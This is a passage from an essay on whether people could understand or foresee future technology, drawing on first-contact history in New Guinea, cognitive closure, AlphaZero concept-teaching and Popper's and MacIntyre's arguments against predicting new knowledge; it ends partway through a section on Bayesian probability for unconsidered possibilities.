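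People in the Australian desert, who lived by hunting and gathering, unlike the New Guinea highlanders, explained aircraft as animals. *Walawurru, the giant eaglehawk* (Kimber 1982) collects seven old people's accounts of the first aircraft to visit central Australia. In 1957 a mining survey party landed a helicopter near a family group at Natawalu, in the Western Australian desert. According to the National Museum of Australia, none of the group had seen a helicopter before, and they took it for a giant wasp or dragonfly. Josephine Nangala remembered running into the trees because she feared the thing, "like a windmill", might cut them up.

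The family soon asked the helicopter's crew to fly a seriously ill ten-year-old boy named Tjungurrayi north to the mission at Balgo, where there was medicine. He recovered and has been known as Helicopter ever since. His family could see that the machine would carry a sick child across the desert faster than anyone could walk, even without knowing how a rotor produces lift.

Steel needed even less explanation. According to Australian Screen's notes on another clip from the documentary, the highlanders' fear quickly turned into a desire for knives and axes, which would help them clear bush, garden and build. Around Mount Hagen, people could fell trees about four times as fast with steel as with stone. The Leahys shot a pig to show what their rifles could do, which frightened the highlanders but also taught them something about the gun's limitations.

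Salisbury-Rowswell's *Economic change among the Siane tribes of New Guinea* describes a people who took up steel largely on their own. In 1933 the Siane had only stone tools, and within about twenty years steel had completely replaced stone. Europeans did not directly affect Siane life for the first twelve of those years, so the Siane's own values and exchange relationships determined how the change happened.

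Later contacts show how far such learning can go. In July 1974 the doctor and anthropologist Wulf Schiefenhövel arrived with a research team among the Eipo, who lived in an isolated valley in the Indonesian half of New Guinea and worked with stone adzes. The Eipo counted by touching points on the body, from the left little finger, over the crown of the head, to the right little finger, which stood for 25. In *The Dramatic Pace of Acculturation* (2019), Schiefenhövel reports that he never saw anyone subtract with this system. Yet almost everyone, including older people, later learned to handle prices in Indonesian rupiah, at about 13,000 to the euro. Schiefenhövel thinks they learned this mostly from one another, because the schools were often inadequate.

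By 2014 around thirty Eipo were studying at the university in the provincial capital, and most of those living at the coast had mobile phones. Others repaired motorbikes or ran shops stocked by air. The Eipo had built three airstrips in forty years, the last on their own initiative. When four of them visited a museum in Munich in 2010, one asked whether the stone adzes on display came from New Guinea or had belonged to the Germans' own ancestors. Schiefenhövel had hoped they would see that the Germans' machines had humble beginnings too.

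This evidence calls for caution, partly because the New Guinea highlanders were farmers, not hunter-gatherers. Munster describes those of the Goroka Valley as skilled subsistence farmers with sophisticated stone tools. They already traded over long distances and had adopted the sweet potato within the previous 400 years, so they were used to new crops and imported goods. Much of the testimony is also decades old, and Munster warns that repetition, emotion and later beliefs can reshape such memories. Schieffelin (2009), in *Early Contact as Drama and Manipulation in the Southern Highlands*, notes the dramatic and romantic appeal of first-contact stories, which could affect which ones people choose to tell.

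Not everyone wanted what the outsiders brought. The Ankave, who live in a remote part of Papua New Guinea, showed little interest in modern life. The encounters were also often violent. The Leahys and their guards shot people as well as pigs, and a society that changes under those conditions is not simply choosing the best tools available.

Social consequences caused more trouble than devices. Yee describes how prospectors destroyed the local economy by flying in planeloads of the shells that highlanders used as valuables. In the 1980s members of the Ganiga tribe went into the coffee business with Joe Leahy, Michael's son by a highland woman, expecting to become rich. The world price of coffee collapsed just as the first crop ripened, and Smithsonian magazine reports that the Ganiga were baffled. Leahy had grown coffee since his teens, but he had not foreseen the collapse either and had promised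 his partner that they would be up to their necks in money.

The encounters show that a gap in knowledge between equal minds can close within a generation or two once people have the devices and someone to learn from, but not that anyone could have closed it in advance. No highlander described a gramophone before 1930, and we will have no devices from the future to inspect. First contact therefore supports the premise that people could not describe some later mechanisms, but it is strong evidence against the idea that they could never have understood them.

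### The comparison with chimpanzees

A hunter-gatherer's baby brought up in a modern city would learn to use a telephone and could grow up to design one, but a chimpanzee brought up in the same home would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used this difference to suggest how far other minds might exceed ours. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he points out that chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophy and society. Humans, he argues, may likewise be unable to form a realistic intuitive understanding of life as a radically enhanced human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a form of machine intelligence at least as far above ours in quality as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

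The comparison suggests that if such minds existed and built technology, we might be unable to understand their devices even with a teacher. That would be a greater barrier than strong uncontainability, which we could overcome if someone explained the missing facts.

Bostrom's own claims are more careful than that. The first is about what a life would feel like, and people can understand the mechanism behind an experience very well without being able to imagine the experience. Zoologists can explain how a bat finds a moth by echo, for example, though nobody knows what it is like to be a bat. The second claim uses a comparison to describe a possible kind of intelligence, but it does not establish that such a mind would build things we could not understand.

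### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some truths are out of reach. He defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that property or theory, however much anyone taught it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason to think that the series ends with minds that can grasp everything.

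His main example is consciousness, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience.
2. People could form a concept of this property only by looking inward at their experiences or by studying the brain from the outside.
3. Looking inward reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Studying the brain reveals only physical things in space, and the theories that explain those observations never need to mention experience.
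5. So people cannot form a concept of the property.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. McGinn held that scientists extend their concepts by analogy with what they observe, as when they imagine molecules as very small objects. Quantum mechanics makes this doubtful, because physicists learn to work with mathematical objects that resemble nothing anyone has observed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that a monkey that cannot understand electrons cannot understand questions about them either, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens the analogy with animals, although people may be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer.

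Even if McGinn is right that humans can't understand how the brain produces consciousness, that may not matter for technology. Such a limit would matter only if it covered something a device relies on, and even then, engineers often use effects they can't explain. Edmond Becquerel observed the photovoltaic effect in 1839, before there was a theory to explain it.

The more general case for closure is that natural selection shaped human brains for survival, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they could also grasp every truth. Schiefenhövel agrees that the brain is primarily an organ for survival and not necessarily for finding truths, but he draws an optimistic lesson about its flexibility from the history of the Eipo. They learned to do sums in rupiah and repair motorbikes, though human brains did not evolve for either task. Their success shows that evolution can produce abilities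 far wider than the ones it selected for, but not that those abilities have no limit.

### Deutsch on universal explanation

The physicist David Deutsch denies any such limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can, so a faster computer only finishes sooner.

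Deutsch argues that brains are physical systems, so whatever a superior brain does when it understands something is a computation. A person with enough paper, or with a computer, could carry out the same computation. A superior mind's only advantages would then be speed and memory, and people can add to both with machines. He also thinks that calling part of nature inexplicable amounts to appealing to magic, because the same claim could excuse any failure to explain something.

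The argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. Someone who spent a million years following written rules could reproduce, step by step, the thoughts of a vastly superior mind. That person might understand every rule and have no idea what the thoughts are about. In that trivial sense, people could "simulate" an understanding they do not have. Deutsch would reply that understanding is itself a program, which a person could come to run with enough added speed and memory. But someone whose brain has been extended that far may no longer be the kind of person the question was about.

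So Deutsch and his critics can agree on the facts about computation and still disagree about whether some explanations are closed to us, depending on whether "us" means human beings as they are now or anything they could become. Only the first meaning is of much use to someone who wants to describe future technology today, because nobody alive could finish an explanation that takes a million years to follow, even if it could be understood in principle.

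### Whether the step from chimpanzee to human can happen again

The essayist Magnus Vinding objects to the comparison for a different reason. Vinding writes that researchers who study what makes humans unusual point to our ability to learn language, our strong tendency to learn from others and our cooperativeness. These traits let humans represent complex ideas in symbols and improve on their ancestors' inventions, neither of which chimpanzees can do at all. In both cases the change was from nothing to something, and Vinding argues that it can happen only once. Going from no physics to some physics is a different kind of step from making existing physics more accurate.

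He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of the mind, so he thinks they can understand much about many possible minds, including ones more capable than their own.

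Vinding also points out that much of the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans came from culture. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but nobody around them could teach it. If so, the hunter-gatherers of 15,000 years ago were more like us than like chimpanzees in what they could have learned.

Archaeologists have tried to locate that divide by studying tools. In *Biology is only part of the story* (2008), Dwight Read and Sander van der Leeuw compared stone tools from different periods by how many things the maker had to keep in mind at once. They proposed that biological limits on thinking, especially on short-term working memory, held toolmaking back during the first part of human history. In their account, once those limits were no longer the constraint, progress depended on concepts, which people can teach and improve, so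 technology began to change faster.

This hypothesis about minds rests largely on evidence from stone tools. Working memory may also be a poor measure of the difference, since chimpanzees, according to Vinding, have better working memory than humans in some respects. An experiment with living people at least fits the part about culture. In *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making*, Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues (2023) found that people with experience of other crafts made better stone tools on their first try, and that training afterward had more effect on their brains. What people have already learned therefore affects how well they learn to make a tool, even when they have the same kind of brain.

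If Read and van der Leeuw are right, biology stopped limiting the tools people had tried to make. It could limit people again when they attempt some far more demanding technology, just as a low doorway that children can walk through may stop them once they grow.

Vinding's argument has a similar gap. It shows that humans could acquire language for the first time only once, but it doesn't show that language was the last step of its kind. Before anyone had symbols, nobody could have described what was missing. Vinding can list only the steps that humans have already taken, and if there is another, people who haven't taken it probably couldn't describe it either.

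Hanson and Naam also claim less than the ability to describe future technology. We can understand the general nature of a mind, or the limits on a giant computer, without knowing what that mind would invent. Naam can say how much a Matrioshka brain could compute, but not what it would compute or why. This partial understanding is still far more than a chimpanzee has of a university, so the comparison is misleading if people take it to mean that we could know nothing at all.

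### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Chess lets us examine the dispute using actual minds, because computers have long played it better than any human. Vinding estimates the size of the gap with the Elo system, which rates players by their results. A beginner might be rated 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. On these figures, Carlsen is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

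Chess ratings measure who wins rather than what each player understands, and a player rated 700 points below an opponent could expect to win only about 1.5 percent of the time. Chess also has a limit on skill, because no one can play better than perfectly. Technology may have no limit that anyone could come near. Vinding admits that chess is too limited to settle the matter.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, asked more directly whether people can learn the concepts used by a superhuman chess program. They studied AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, without human examples. Its neural network turns each position it considers into long lists of numbers. The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and searched for directions that accounted for AlphaZero's plans over several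 moves. They preferred directions that involved as few of the numbers as possible.

They then discarded most of the candidates. To count as new, a concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones. It also had to be teachable, so they checked whether another AI that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and do better as a result. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

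Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. At every stage, each player had three or four concepts with four puzzles per concept, so we can work out the number of correct answers from the percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
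|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. One puzzle shows the kind of idea they were learning. A grandmaster playing White put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king, which in one line let White give up the queen and keep developing the other pieces. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it achieved. The same player's score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four.

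The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers. Some of the improvement could have come from the players learning to expect unusual moves, or from easier puzzles in the last round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They also describe a player who found AlphaZero's move for one concept before the training but missed it on a later puzzle.

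The selection of concepts matters more for the question of closure. By keeping only concepts that another machine could learn, the researchers removed many of those a human was least likely to grasp. The ideas that remained combined familiar things, such as space, pawn weaknesses and queen sacrifices, in ways that broke the usual rules of good play. They resembled the air conditioner more than the transistor, since the grandmasters already had the concepts needed to follow an explanation. The study shows that people can understand some of what a superhuman player knows, but it could not have shown that they can understand all of it.

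### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because its problems aren't confined to a fixed board and the work includes forming new concepts. AI systems solved major open problems during 2026, often with proofs that a computer could check. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every line of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. After that, they can know that a theorem is true without knowing why.

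Unlike Becquerel's device, a checked proof shows every step of the reasoning. A reader could verify all the steps and still miss the idea that connects them.

Many mathematicians care most about that idea. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Michael Harris of Columbia University had argued in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. The mathematician William Thurston had already written in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

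These claims about what mathematics is for do not imply that the new proofs are beyond human minds, and what happened in 2026 gives little reason to think so. In December, for example, Anthropic posted a proof by one of its models that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the paper is five pages long and that the company's researchers confirmed the argument. A five-page proof that specialists can check is no less accessible to them than other difficult mathematics.

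Length alone does not make a proof incomprehensible in principle. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to about 15,000 pages. Few people could remember all of it, but many specialists divided the work over decades, and each part made sense to somebody. AI systems may produce proofs faster than people can study them, which would leave a growing number of results that nobody has understood yet.

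Plus (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 Fields Medallists, ended his medal lecture by suggesting that AI will become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, producing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. A definition introduces a concept, so AI's advantage would then extend to the kind of knowledge that people find hardest to acquire. But students regularly learn new definitions, and a system good enough to invent one might also be good at teaching it.

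When people do not understand a new result, they cannot immediately tell whether they will understand it later or never will be able to. One successful explanation shows that people can understand it, but repeated failures do not show that they cannot, because a better teacher or a new concept might succeed. Humans can be confident about the limits of chimpanzees because they understand the lesson that the chimpanzee fails to learn. No human could check a human limit in the same way, because the examiner would also have failed to learn the lesson. People would therefore collect evidence like the grandmasters' scores and the five-page proof whether or not there are truths that humans cannot understand. This evidence shows that superhuman ability in a field does not by itself put its results beyond human understanding, but it does not settle whether anything else does.

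## The argument that new knowledge cannot be predicted

Even if people could understand every future technology once someone explained it, they might still be unable to foresee it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book about politics, that logic alone rules out predicting anything that depends on new knowledge. By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws people can use to predict its course, as Marxists did when they said that socialism would replace capitalism. According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2024), Popper wanted to remove the intellectual support for revolutionary politics.

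### Popper's five steps

The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's own outline, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history that would serve as a basis for prediction.
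5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Popper found convincing in itself. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would have been part of what was known in 1957, not a later discovery.

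Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He said he had a proof, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he drew the same conclusion about whole societies. As a rough illustration, suppose a computer had to give today the answer that it will calculate tomorrow. It would have to calculate the answer today, so tomorrow's result would no longer be new. A second, faster computer could calculate it first, but if that computer belongs to the same society, the society has only learned the answer sooner.

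This reasoning applies only to predicting complete answers. Before multiplying 4,817 by 362 on paper, a person can know that the result will have seven digits and end in 4, without knowing all the digits.

In *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, McDonough (2021) sets the formal proof aside and traces the second step to Popper's view that the future is not fixed in advance. Popper contrasted clocks, which are orderly and dependable, with clouds, which change shape unpredictably, and thought the world was more like a cloud than Newton's physics suggests. This is a weaker reason than a logical one, because disorder makes forecasts less reliable the further ahead they reach, as with the weather, but doesn't make them contradictory.

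### Predictions that Popper allowed

Popper said his argument applied to historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge might influence them, and that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. McDonough's example is a forecast that particular tax cuts, in precisely specified circumstances, will make the American economy grow by 2 to 3 percent over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes.

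Popper thought that most predictions in the natural sciences also have this conditional form. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is stable, repetitive and isolated from outside disturbances. Human society has none of these properties. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

McDonough illustrates the effect of new knowledge with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how farming would improve. But he could have made a better forecast, without describing synthetic fertiliser, by allowing for farmers finding some way to get much more food from the same land. His failure is therefore a poor example of the impossibility Popper had in mind.

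The step from the second claim to the third is also too quick. The philosopher David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, points out that people who cannot foresee every important development may still foresee some. A Marxist could accept the second claim and insist that the end of capitalism is one of the developments we can foresee. Gordon mentions an obvious reply but does not state it. Presumably it is that new knowledge might prevent that outcome. In McDonough's account, capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and change it in time. This reply works well against Marx, but not against a prediction that people in hot countries will still want cool houses.

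McDonough also objects that Popper's first step is about human knowledge in general, while the second is only about scientific knowledge. McDonough thinks this gap leaves room for Oswald Spengler, who wrote about the rise and decline of cultures and claimed to sense their destiny by intuition rather than science. In one of McDonough's examples, a boy learns what usually happens to young offenders, sincerely promises in church to reform, and returns late that night to rob the collection box. His uncle, a policeman for 35 years, had doubted the promise. Experience of similar cases seems enough to explain the uncle's doubts, so the story is weak support for intuitions about destiny. It does show that people can learn a great deal and go on behaving as before. For technology, Popper could close the gap by writing "scientific knowledge" in both steps, because scientific knowledge has obviously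 influenced history, as in McDonough's own example of antibiotics.

The first step is a generalisation about history, and Popper expected it to remain true. He was therefore willing to make at least one long-range forecast, that new knowledge would keep changing how people live.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known example of the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). In a conversation in the Old Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first person answers by describing a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because describing it has already invented it.

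MacIntyre challenged the authority of managers and officials who claim to use social science to predict and control behaviour. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists his four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. One is radical conceptual innovation, an invention or discovery that needs a concept nobody had before. The others are people's inability to predict some of their own future actions, the game-like way they respond to one another, and pure chance. MacIntyre accepted that people can make more modest predictions, and even thought that human life could not go well without them.

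Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's general argument that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent". To predict the concept, a person would have to work it out now, which contradicts the prediction that somebody will work it out only later.

This improves on Popper's version, which does not distinguish between two ways of gaining knowledge. Sometimes people find evidence for an idea they already have. The physicist Ralph Alpher, for example, proposed that the birth of the universe had left behind a faint radiation, and years later two radio astronomers found it by accident while trying to get rid of a hiss in their antenna. Nobody knew beforehand that the radiation was there, but Alpher had described it. At other times, people form an idea that nobody had before. Popper's slogan about today and tomorrow covers both cases, but only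 the second, which involves unawareness rather than ordinary uncertainty, makes a detailed prediction impossible.

Many inventions need no radically new concept. Ballor discusses a speech in which Bill Gates predicted advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that could read handwriting. Ballor notes that these advances combined or altered existing concepts, so MacIntyre's argument does not apply to them.

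The wheel also suits the argument unusually well because a description of a wheel is nearly enough to make one. Babbage's drawings fully defined a calculating engine, but nobody built it for well over a century. The argument also requires the concept to be new to everyone, including the person making the prediction. In 1930 an Australian could have predicted that the highlanders of New Guinea would soon be using steel axes, and described the axes in detail, because they were already familiar to Australians.

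In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre concluded that social scientists could never give scientific explanations, because human affairs are not predictable enough. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, which would make social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's position but thought that human events are often unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves help make the events what they are. Taylor's point matters more for predicting a technology's social consequences than for predicting the device itself. Whether the telephone strengthens friendships, for instance, depends partly on what people come to regard as keeping in touch.

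### Taleb's version

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about uncertainty, revived the argument in *The Black Swan* (2007) and credited Popper with it. Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker who has to write a report on the future for the tribe's chief planner. The report will miss most of what matters if it omits the wheel, but a thinker who can predict the wheel already knows what it looks like and can start building it.

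Taleb connects this with a theorem in statistics called the law of iterated expectations. If E(X | today) is a person's best estimate of some quantity X given what they know today, then:

E( E(X | tomorrow) | today ) = E(X | today)

The estimate a person expects to hold tomorrow is the one they hold today. Taleb gives the example of a woman who is sure that tomorrow she will know for certain that her boyfriend has been cheating. She already knows it today, so she has no reason to wait before acting on it.

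Under the law, people can still expect to learn something. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and X is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Today's best estimate of X is 0.5. Tomorrow someone will lift the cup, and the estimate will become either 1 or 0. Those two possibilities average 0.5, as the law requires. Everyone knows today that the estimate will change, but not in which direction.

The law also assumes that X is already under consideration. The Stone Age thinker has never thought of a wheel and so has no estimate to revise. Because the theorem applies to people who are uncertain and this thinker is unaware, the analogy helps to explain Taleb's point but does not prove it.

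Taleb summarises the argument by saying that knowledge of future technologies would "almost automatically" allow people to start developing them. This is plausible for the wheel but false for many other technologies, such as flying machines, which people thought about for centuries before anyone knew enough to build one. Taleb observes that mathematicians often find proofs of a theorem soon after hearing that someone else has proved it, even without seeing any details. But those mathematicians know that a proof exists, while someone who has only imagined a flying machine doesn't know whether one can be built.

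### Whether the key step is true by definition

In 2005 the journalist Samuel Brittan wrote that Popper had disposed of futurology altogether, because the future depends on discoveries that "by definition we do not have today". Gordon thinks the flaw in the argument is that it defines future discoveries this way.

On Gordon's reading, Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later and do not know now. It follows that nobody knows any of it now. Someone could still correctly predict what people will come to accept, but the predicted item would then count as present knowledge instead of future knowledge. No successful prediction could therefore be a counterexample to the second step.

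Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer they don't know. The reason is true, but the students may know the answer to every question on the exam. Similarly, Popper's definition does not show that people will ever discover anything we have not foreseen.

Popper has a partial defence, because his sentence about today and tomorrow begins with "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge". He relied on history for the claim that new knowledge would arrive, rather than trying to establish it by definition. His argument therefore rests on evidence, even though he had said that he was refuting historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

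The second step is best read as an expectation that much of our future knowledge will be unforeseen, and the evidence for that is still strong. Gordon accepts that nobody anticipated an enormous amount of past knowledge, and would bet that things we do not know now will influence history. Arthur C. Clarke's table of unexpected inventions is further evidence.

### Describing a function without its mechanism

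Gordon mentions another objection but does not pursue it, because he thinks Popper can be refuted more directly. People may be able to get a general idea of future knowledge without the details, as some did when they predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. This objection is more useful for reasoning about technologies that cannot yet be described. MacIntyre's forecaster has to explain what a wheel is because the prediction is about a wheel. Someone could predict that people would find a way to move a heavy carcass with half as many hands without inventing anything, because that prediction states only a function.

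The thirteenth-century English friar Roger Bacon described several such functions in his *Letter on the Secret Works of Art and of Nature*. He wrote of large ships that would need no rowers and, with one man in control, would travel faster than if they were full of men. He also described chariots that would move at incredible speed without animals, and a flying machine in which a seated man would turn a device to make artificial wings beat the air.

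Engine-powered ships and carriages arrived about six centuries later, and aeroplanes in 1903. Bacon knew nothing about steam engines or petrol, and the only mechanism he described in any detail, beating wings, was not the one that eventually worked.

The list is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because Bacon did not present it as a forecast. He said that people had built these machines in antiquity and in his own time, except perhaps the flying machine. He had not seen one, but he knew of a wise man who had worked out how to make it. He also included a device that nobody has built, with which one man could drag a thousand others towards him against their will. But even if Bacon was partly lucky and partly repeating legends, he described what a motor vehicle does without having the concept of a motor, and MacIntyre's argument does not rule out such descriptions.

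Forecasts of television became more detailed over thirty years. In December 1878, the year of Kate Field's prediction, the magazine *Punch* published a cartoon by George du Maurier in which a couple in England watch a game in Ceylon on a wide screen above their fireplace and talk to their daughter there. In 1900 John Elfreth Watkins predicted in the *Ladies' Home Journal* that within a hundred years people would see around the world through cameras connected electrically to screens thousands of miles away. Watkins named the main parts of the system but still did not explain how they would work.

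In 1908 the engineer Alan Archibald Campbell Swinton went further in a letter to the journal *Nature*, proposing a beam of electrons at each end of the line, with magnets sweeping both beams across the picture in step. The receiving beam would make a fluorescent screen glow. He thought the hard part would be building a transmitter that could turn light and shade into a sufficiently varying current. John Logie Baird demonstrated television in 1926 with a mechanical system based on spinning discs, but electronic television on Campbell Swinton's general principle later replaced it.

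The whole idea of the wheel seems to arrive at once, whereas people had television's function first, then its main parts, and then an outline of its mechanism, all before anyone had a working set. In 1878 du Maurier drew what the device would do, though he could not have drawn the inside of it. Campbell Swinton could be so specific because physicists had recently learned to produce and steer electron beams.

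People can describe a function without having good reason to expect it. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte stated that people would never find out the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, scientists began to work it out from dark lines in the stars' light, which they matched to particular elements. Taleb tells this story as a warning against confident claims about what nobody will ever know. It also shows that a person can describe a future achievement correctly but reject the right forecast because they cannot imagine a mechanism.

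### Functions that need new concepts

This objection fails if even stating a technology's function requires a concept that nobody has yet. X-ray imaging looks like such a case. Soon after discovering X-rays in 1895, Röntgen made a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. Before then, nobody could have described a picture made by rays that pass more easily through flesh than through bone, because nobody had the concept of such rays.

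But people had already wanted to find objects inside a living person without cutting. In 1881 Alexander Graham Bell tried and failed to locate a bullet in the wounded American president, James Garfield, with an electrical metal detector. Whether X-ray imaging escapes the objection therefore depends on how precisely we describe its function. A doctor in 1881 could have predicted that surgeons would one day find bullets without probing for them, but not that they would do it by looking at a shadow picture of the skeleton.

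A better example is the badge that records hospital staff's exposure to radiation. Before 1895 nobody could have wanted one, because nobody knew of the danger. A defender of the objection could reply that people might still have predicted a device to warn workers about a harm they cannot feel. But that description also fits a canary in a coal mine, and nobody could have learned from it which workers needed protection or from what.

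The same reply can be made about any invention if the description is vague enough, but "something useful" describes every invention and predicts almost nothing. The objection from functions is therefore strongest where an old want, such as seeing distant events, can be stated precisely in familiar words, and it weakens as the description has to get vaguer to avoid the new concept.

The laser raises a different problem, because it came before most of its uses. Taleb reports that Charles Townes, one of its inventors, was not thinking of eye surgery when he worked on it, and that colleagues teased him about its irrelevance. Doctors later used lasers to reattach retinas. An eye surgeon before the laser could have asked for a gentler way to repair retinas, but had no reason to look for one in Townes's research. In the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb claims that almost no technology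 of note came from design and planning. The laser's medical uses fit this claim, but the aeroplane does not, since its inventors had set out to fly.

### The limit that survives

The argument establishes only a narrow logical limit. Nobody can spell out a concept and also correctly predict that it will first appear later, because spelling it out makes it appear now. The limit applies to humanity as a whole, or to any group whose members share what they know. It also applies to the parts of a technology separately. Someone in 1890 could have described the steam turbine attached to a nuclear reactor, but could not have fully described the reactor, because that requires the concept of the atomic nucleus.

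Despite this limit, we can predict that conceptual innovation will happen. Ballor argues that we can expect radical innovations on statistical grounds without knowing what they will be. Similarly, a patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what they will contain.

The argument also doesn't rule out forecasts of roughly when a technology will arrive or what it will be for. Watkins predicted television within a hundred years, and it arrived in fewer than thirty. He mentioned only cameras, screens and electrical connections, so he could have made the same forecast even if the mechanism had depended on a concept that nobody formed until 1920.

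A hunter-gatherer could have predicted that people would one day talk to relatives on the far side of the mountains. The prediction would have required no concept of electricity and involved no contradiction, but it would have been hard to find a reason to believe it.

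## Giving probability to what no one has thought of

People often express how strongly they believe a forecast by giving it a probability. When nobody can describe a technology, it is hard to say what the probability would refer to. Philosophers and economists have still proposed ways to assign one, and statisticians have a method that works well for some unseen things, such as undiscovered species.

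### When the list is incomplete

Ordinary probability theory starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and requires their probabilities to add up to 1. A thirteenth-century shipbuilder wondering what will drive the fastest ships in seven hundred years might think only of sails and oars, and give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. That leaves no probability for engines, although the builder has never considered them and so has no reason to dismiss them.

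More evidence can make this worse. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, update them by conditionalisation, which means removing whatever the evidence rules out and scaling up the rest until the total is 1 again. If the builder learns that no crew could ever row fast enough, the probability of oars falls to 0 and that of sails rises to 1. The builder is now certain of something false, despite reasoning correctly from true evidence. Arthur C. Clarke's imaginary scientist of 1890 made the same mistake by ruling out every known source of energy and concluding that two lumps of uranium could not contain any.

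Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that under standard Bayesian updating, the set of possibilities only shrinks as people learn. But in history and everyday life, people keep getting used to things that were once inconceivable.

Conditionalisation cannot add engines to the list later either, because, as Zabell (1992) notes in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, someone who never considered an event has no old belief about it to revise. Richard Price raised the same difficulty in an appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay of 1764. He imagined a die with an unknown number of sides and observed that the first throw shows only that the die has the side that came up.

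### Adding "something else"

The obvious solution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", which makes any list complete, however short. For the shipbuilder, it would cover engines, devices that depend on undiscovered laws of nature, and anything experts have wrongly declared impossible.

The main difficulty appears when new evidence arrives. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a hypothesis depends on how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, compared with how likely it would be under the others. With two listed hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, a catch-all C and evidence E:

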